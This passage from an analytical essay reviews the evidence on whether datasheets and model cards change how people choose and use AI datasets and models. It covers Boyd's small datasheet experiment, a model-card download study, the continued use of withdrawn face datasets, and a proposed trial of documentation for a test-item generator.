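This gives a probability of 0.12 for exactly seven and 0.15 for seven or more. The two-sided form of Fisher's exact test also adds the probabilities of results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, here three or fewer, which brings the total to about 0.22. If datasheets did nothing, about 22 in every 100 experiments like this one would still produce a difference at least this lopsided.

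The estimated effect is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −9 to 69. The data are therefore compatible with the datasheet slightly reducing the number of people who raise issues or more than doubling it.

A larger experiment could settle this. Suppose the true shares are the ones Boyd observed, $p_1 = 0.636$ with a datasheet and $p_2 = 0.333$ without, with a mean of $\bar{p} = 0.485$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

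$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 42.$$

Fisher's test is slightly stricter and would need a few more people. With groups of 11 and 12, Boyd had less than a one in three chance of a significant result even if the true effect was as large as the one observed. If the true effect is half that size, a study needs more than 160 people per group.

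Boyd also sorted the remarks herself, using recordings that showed her whether a datasheet was open. Some remarks were borderline, such as calling facial recognition "scary". She wasn't confident enough in the timing to compare how soon people in each group noticed a problem. The sessions took place during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which may have made people in both groups more likely to think of race and policing. If so, the experiment might understate the effect of datasheets at other times.

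### From noticing to deciding

Engineers who noticed a problem disagreed about what to do. The datasheet reported the imbalance in the photographs, but engineers could not learn from it which mix of people the client needed. Most discussed changing the mix, but with different targets. Four wanted it to match the shops' location or customers, four wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted it to match the criminal population. Two wanted whatever mix made the system about equally accurate for everyone. Some would have collected more photographs, while one, who had no datasheet, planned to darken the skin in existing ones automatically.

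Four engineers suggested looking for a different dataset, and all four had datasheets. This is the experiment's only evidence about choosing a different artifact. The result is nominally stronger than the main one, with a p-value of about 0.04 on Fisher's test. But Boyd recorded more than a dozen kinds of proposal, so one such result would be unsurprising if the groups were compared on each. Engineers with datasheets were also more likely to propose some action during the interview (five did, compared with two without datasheets), but nobody replaced a dataset. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

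Boyd thinks knowing more about the data's origin may have given the four the confidence to reject it. The datasheet may also have given some false comfort. The engineer who spent the longest on the ethical issues, more than nine minutes, took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had probably already discussed the concerns. This engineer still read it critically, but a busier one might not have.

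Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, conclude from Boyd's work that documentation can help people think about ethics but isn't always necessary for it. People in both of Boyd's groups had trouble turning their concerns into concrete plans.

### Cards added to popular models

To measure choices outside a laboratory, researchers have to change real documents and see what users do. Liang and colleagues did this with model cards in November 2022. They picked 42 Hugging Face models from 2021 or 2022 that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads and had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a card of about 600 words for each model, and each card took 40 minutes on average.

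The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. As controls, they randomly sampled 92 models that met the same conditions and did not change their pages. They divided each model's downloads by its earlier average, so the most popular models would not dominate, and tested whether downloads changed more for the models with new cards than for the controls.

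In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the controls, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the controls did not change significantly.

The Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch, doesn't easily explain why the batches differ. It fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and it affected the controls too. The averages are also sensitive to single models. If one model in a batch of 16 quadrupled its downloads for some unrelated reason, the batch average would rise by 19 percentage points. The two batches together justify little more than the larger randomised studies that Liang and colleagues call for.

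Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people made better choices. If the generator's card says that its items are unsuitable for medicine, the user at the pharmacy chain will read this and leave, so the download count will be one lower than if the card had left it out. A longer page might also attract users just because it includes code for running the model or makes the project look well maintained.

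The experiment also concerned models, not datasets. A person choosing a model can often try it on a few examples in minutes, but can't find out so quickly who is missing from a dataset of a million items. Cards might therefore matter more for datasets, or they might matter less if people pick a dataset because earlier papers used it and they need comparable scores.

Other research on models has relied on correlations. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) scored the documentation of the 15,000 most popular models and compared the scores with downloads, likes and the number of projects that depend on each model. It reports that better documentation significantly influences which models people select, but adds that the relationship may not be causal. Well-documented datasets account for most dataset downloads, but that relationship may not be causal either. *Toward Reusability of AI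 Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) used Hugging Face pages from December 2025 to relate the reuse of models to how closely their cards follow a proposed standard template. Creators who follow a template probably differ from those who don't in other ways that attract users, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the card.

### What readers say about cards

Researchers more often ask readers whether a document would help them. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form for benchmarks that covers their goals, data, scoring, limitations and out-of-scope uses. (Raman and colleagues' BenchmarkCard, which has a column for the practitioner, is a different form.) Sokol, Daly and colleagues had a language model draft 100 cards from published papers, then interviewed ten people who use benchmarks and surveyed benchmark authors by email.

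The ten users, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, described how they look for benchmarks, then read an example card. A strong majority said such cards would help them select and understand benchmarks. More than half also asked for sample items or direct comparisons with similar benchmarks. These requests are probably the most useful result, because people tend to be specific about what is missing even when they want to be polite about the rest.

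Ten of the 25 authors who replied said the card for their benchmark was correct or needed only minor changes. Others corrected dataset sizes and descriptions of how the benchmark worked. The users who praised the cards could not have spotted such mistakes in the card for a benchmark they didn't know.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the cards support better decisions, but they measured stated preference. No participant had to choose a benchmark, and no group worked without a card. Users who like the cards might still choose badly with them. One said they would read the overview first, which "would be enough for me to decide" whether a benchmark was useful. An overview of the generator might say that it tests whether chatbots give way to mistaken opinions. The user at the pharmacy chain is looking for exactly that, and if she stopped there she would miss the warning about medicine.

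*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closer to testing behaviour because participants had to complete a task. It compared a short card with a longer report, both covering the risks and benefits of AI uses rather than datasets. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59, and compliance experts gave them 69 and 58. Participants also did better work with the card. Everyone had a document, so the study doesn't show whether people do better with documentation than without it. It does suggest that shortening a document can help people use it, at least when the shorter version keeps what the task requires.

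### Datasets that people kept using

Sceptics can point to datasets that people used after the creators had withdrawn them or restricted their use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced three collections of images of people through nearly 1,000 papers that cited them or something derived from them. Two of the collections were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of face photographs, and DukeMTMC, which contained video for tracking people across several cameras. Their creators withdrew them in 2019 after an investigation criticised how they had collected the images and how others were using them.

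Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. In a 20% sample of the papers, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including their derivatives, in papers published in 2020. The full numbers were probably several times higher. Most of this use was through derivatives, such as cleaned or cropped versions that other researchers hosted. The original MS-Celeb-1M was also still available on Academic Torrents and Archive.org.

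This is weaker evidence against documentation than it looks, because users had little to read about why the datasets were withdrawn. Peng and colleagues found only filler text on the MS-Celeb-1M website, and the DukeMTMC address no longer worked. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data because its research challenge was over, which gives users no reason to stop using their copies. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not on the dataset's own pages.

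Some people did know the history and used the data anyway. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) explained that Microsoft had removed MS-Celeb-1M, but used a cleaned version that a group at Imperial College London still offered. The researchers wanted to study a realistic system and inform the debate about collecting faces, and they limited the data's use to that study. A fuller document would probably not have changed this considered decision.

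Derivatives remain in use seven years after the withdrawal. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026), a paper on hiding people's identity in photographs, lists one among its sources and acknowledges that the people pictured did not give individual consent. The researchers release no images, restrict access to research use and remove entries on request. Knowing about the problem did not lead them to choose other data. It may have changed how they handled the data, but the paper can't show what they would have done without that knowledge.

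It is hard to tell whether such use has declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 that it attributes to Peng and colleagues. But those 21 projects offered models already trained on the data, and the two teams searched in different ways, so the drop may reflect differences between the searches more than a change in use.

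### Limits that get lost or ignored

Restrictions on use are a better test than withdrawals, because the creators did put them in writing. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Of the 21 GitHub projects that offered models trained on it, three kept that condition and 18 used licences that allow commercial use. Someone who downloaded one of those 18 models would have had no warning of the restriction unless they traced the training data.

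ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, has a similar condition, but widely used software such as Keras and PyTorch includes models trained on the dataset. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which people asked whether they could use such models commercially. One person replied that almost everybody assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, because anything else would be "extremely inconvenient". Representatives of both software projects thought that such use was generally fine, but neither could give an official answer. These people had read the condition but couldn't tell from its wording what it meant for a trained model.

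Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face recognition test from 2007, is the clearest case of companies ignoring a stated limit. In 2019 its creators added a disclaimer warning against using it to conclude that a system is suitable for commercial purposes, partly because the test lacked diversity. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems being advertised with their scores on it. The disclaimer had no legal force, and a high score was good publicity. The companies seem to have disregarded the disclaimer intentionally, or at least to have been indifferent to it, and better wording would not remove the incentive to advertise high scores.

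Even legal terms do little when a dataset's creators can't enforce them. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) examined MegaFace, a collection of face photographs. Licences barred commercial use of 69% of its images, but citations showed that companies had obtained the dataset, and its creators had no easy way to restrict them to research use.

These cases still can't show how often documentation works, because papers that use a restricted dataset leave a record, while people who read the terms and choose other data usually don't. They do show that a warning fails when people copy the data without it. The UK Data Service's rule that variable names start with "synth_" addresses this problem. A creator could similarly put the dataset's main limits in a column of the file, though a user could still delete it.

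### The case for scepticism

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from people who favour documentation. Winecoff and Bogen, who work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, reviewed 37 proposed documentation forms and 22 empirical studies. They found reasonable arguments that documentation could inform users, support communication between teams, prompt ethical reflection and improve practice in general. But they write that evidence directly linking documentation to better governance outcomes "is limited".

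Most forms in their list of publications have had little testing. Of the 37 publications, four had no evaluation and 26 had only a feasibility analysis, in which somebody filled in the form for a real or hypothetical case. That can show that people are able to complete a form, but not that anybody benefits from reading it. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found the same lack of testing in tools meant to help users examine datasets.

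The studies described so far are concentrated at the start of the scale:

| Outcome | Evidence | Comparison with no document? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Boyd: 10 of 11 opened a datasheet | Not applicable |
| Noticing a problem | Boyd: 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 | Yes, random assignment |
| Choosing a different artifact | Boyd: proposals only; Liang and colleagues: more downloads in one of two batches | Yes, but neither measured whether the choice was suitable |
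| Using it differently | Peng and colleagues: restrictions often lost or ignored | No |
| Better results in deployment | None found | None |

Sokol and colleagues belong in none of these rows, since they asked people what they thought they would do.

Documentation can also mislead its readers. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose. One participant expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching. In another study they review, readers struggled with accuracy figures. People who misread a document could make a worse decision than they would have made without it.

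Readers who understand the problem may also lack the power to act on it. According to Winecoff and Bogen, practitioners often have little influence over their organisation's goals and deadlines. The user at the pharmacy chain might read that the generator is unsuitable for medicine and recommend a pharmacist's review, but if a manager decides that the launch can't wait, her reading the card won't have made the chatbot any safer.

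These points are strong reasons not to promise that documentation will improve AI systems. They also weaken the case for a rule that takes up a great deal of creators' time, especially since Heger and colleagues' participants gave mostly minimal answers when researchers asked them to fill in a form.

### What the defenders can reply

The evidence is also too weak to conclude that documentation has no effect. Boyd's experiment was too small to detect even a large effect, and Liang's two batches disagree. Nobody appears to have run a trial of whether documentation improves results in deployment. The benefit is unproven, but sceptics have no estimate of its size.

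This reply is stronger when the documentation takes less time to write. A small chance of preventing one serious misuse could justify spending forty minutes on a model card. Bender and Friedman allowed two to three hours for a data statement. For an organisation with hundreds of datasets, that adds up to weeks of work, and Winecoff and Bogen warn that it could take attention away from the riskiest systems. Longer forms therefore need better evidence to justify them.

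Documentation also helps auditors, even when it doesn't change what users do. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot confirms a wrong dose and an auditor investigates. If the generator's card warned against medical use, the auditor can ask why the chain used the generator anyway. If there was no warning, she can ask the creators what they knew about their filter. Either way, she needs a record from before the incident, even if nobody at the chain read it.

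Winecoff and Bogen point out that someone auditing an organisation's processes can test the finished system but can't learn from it who reviewed the data or why the team removed certain items. In the narrower case audited by Houssiau and colleagues, the auditor could test the generator only because its card listed the statistics it used.

The argument that documentation helps auditors is stronger than the argument about users, but it holds only if auditors can see the document and the document is accurate. Winecoff and Bogen list audits as one way documentation could help, not as a demonstrated result. A fair test would give auditors systems with known faults, some with documentation and some without, and compare how many faults they find.

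### Trials that nobody has run

There appears to be no trial, from 2026 or earlier, of documentation for a data generator. The closest recent studies compare formats for describing AI uses or examine how model cards relate to reuse. The gap is serious because users can change a generator's settings and so invalidate its creators' checks.

Generators would also be easier to study than datasets in one respect, because the software can record what every user changes. Researchers could recruit professional chatbot testers and ask each to build a test for a pharmacy's chatbot with the generator of mistaken opinions. Everyone would get the generator, and a random half would also get its card, which warns about medicines. The researchers would not mention the card, just as Boyd did not urge anyone to open the datasheet.

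They could then measure all five outcomes in one trial:

1. The software records who opens the card and for how long.
2. Participants write down any concerns about their test before anyone asks about medicines.
3. The researchers offer a second, pharmacist-written set of items and count who switches to it.
4. Among those who keep the generator, they count who has an expert check the medical items.
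5. A panel of pharmacists scores how well each finished test picks out, from several chatbots, the ones that give way to customers on doses.

The fifth measure only approximates deployment, since no real customers take part, but it is much closer to deployment than a download count is. The third measure would need a moderately large trial, with about 93 people per group by the same calculation as for Boyd's experiment, if 50% of people without a card and 70% of people with one switched to the better set.

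A third group could get only one question, such as "Is there any subject on which these items might be wrong?" Boyd's interviews suggest that this question might do nearly as well as the card at making people notice a problem. It would probably do worse at helping them decide what to do, because only the creators know that medicines are missing because of the filter, not the topic list.
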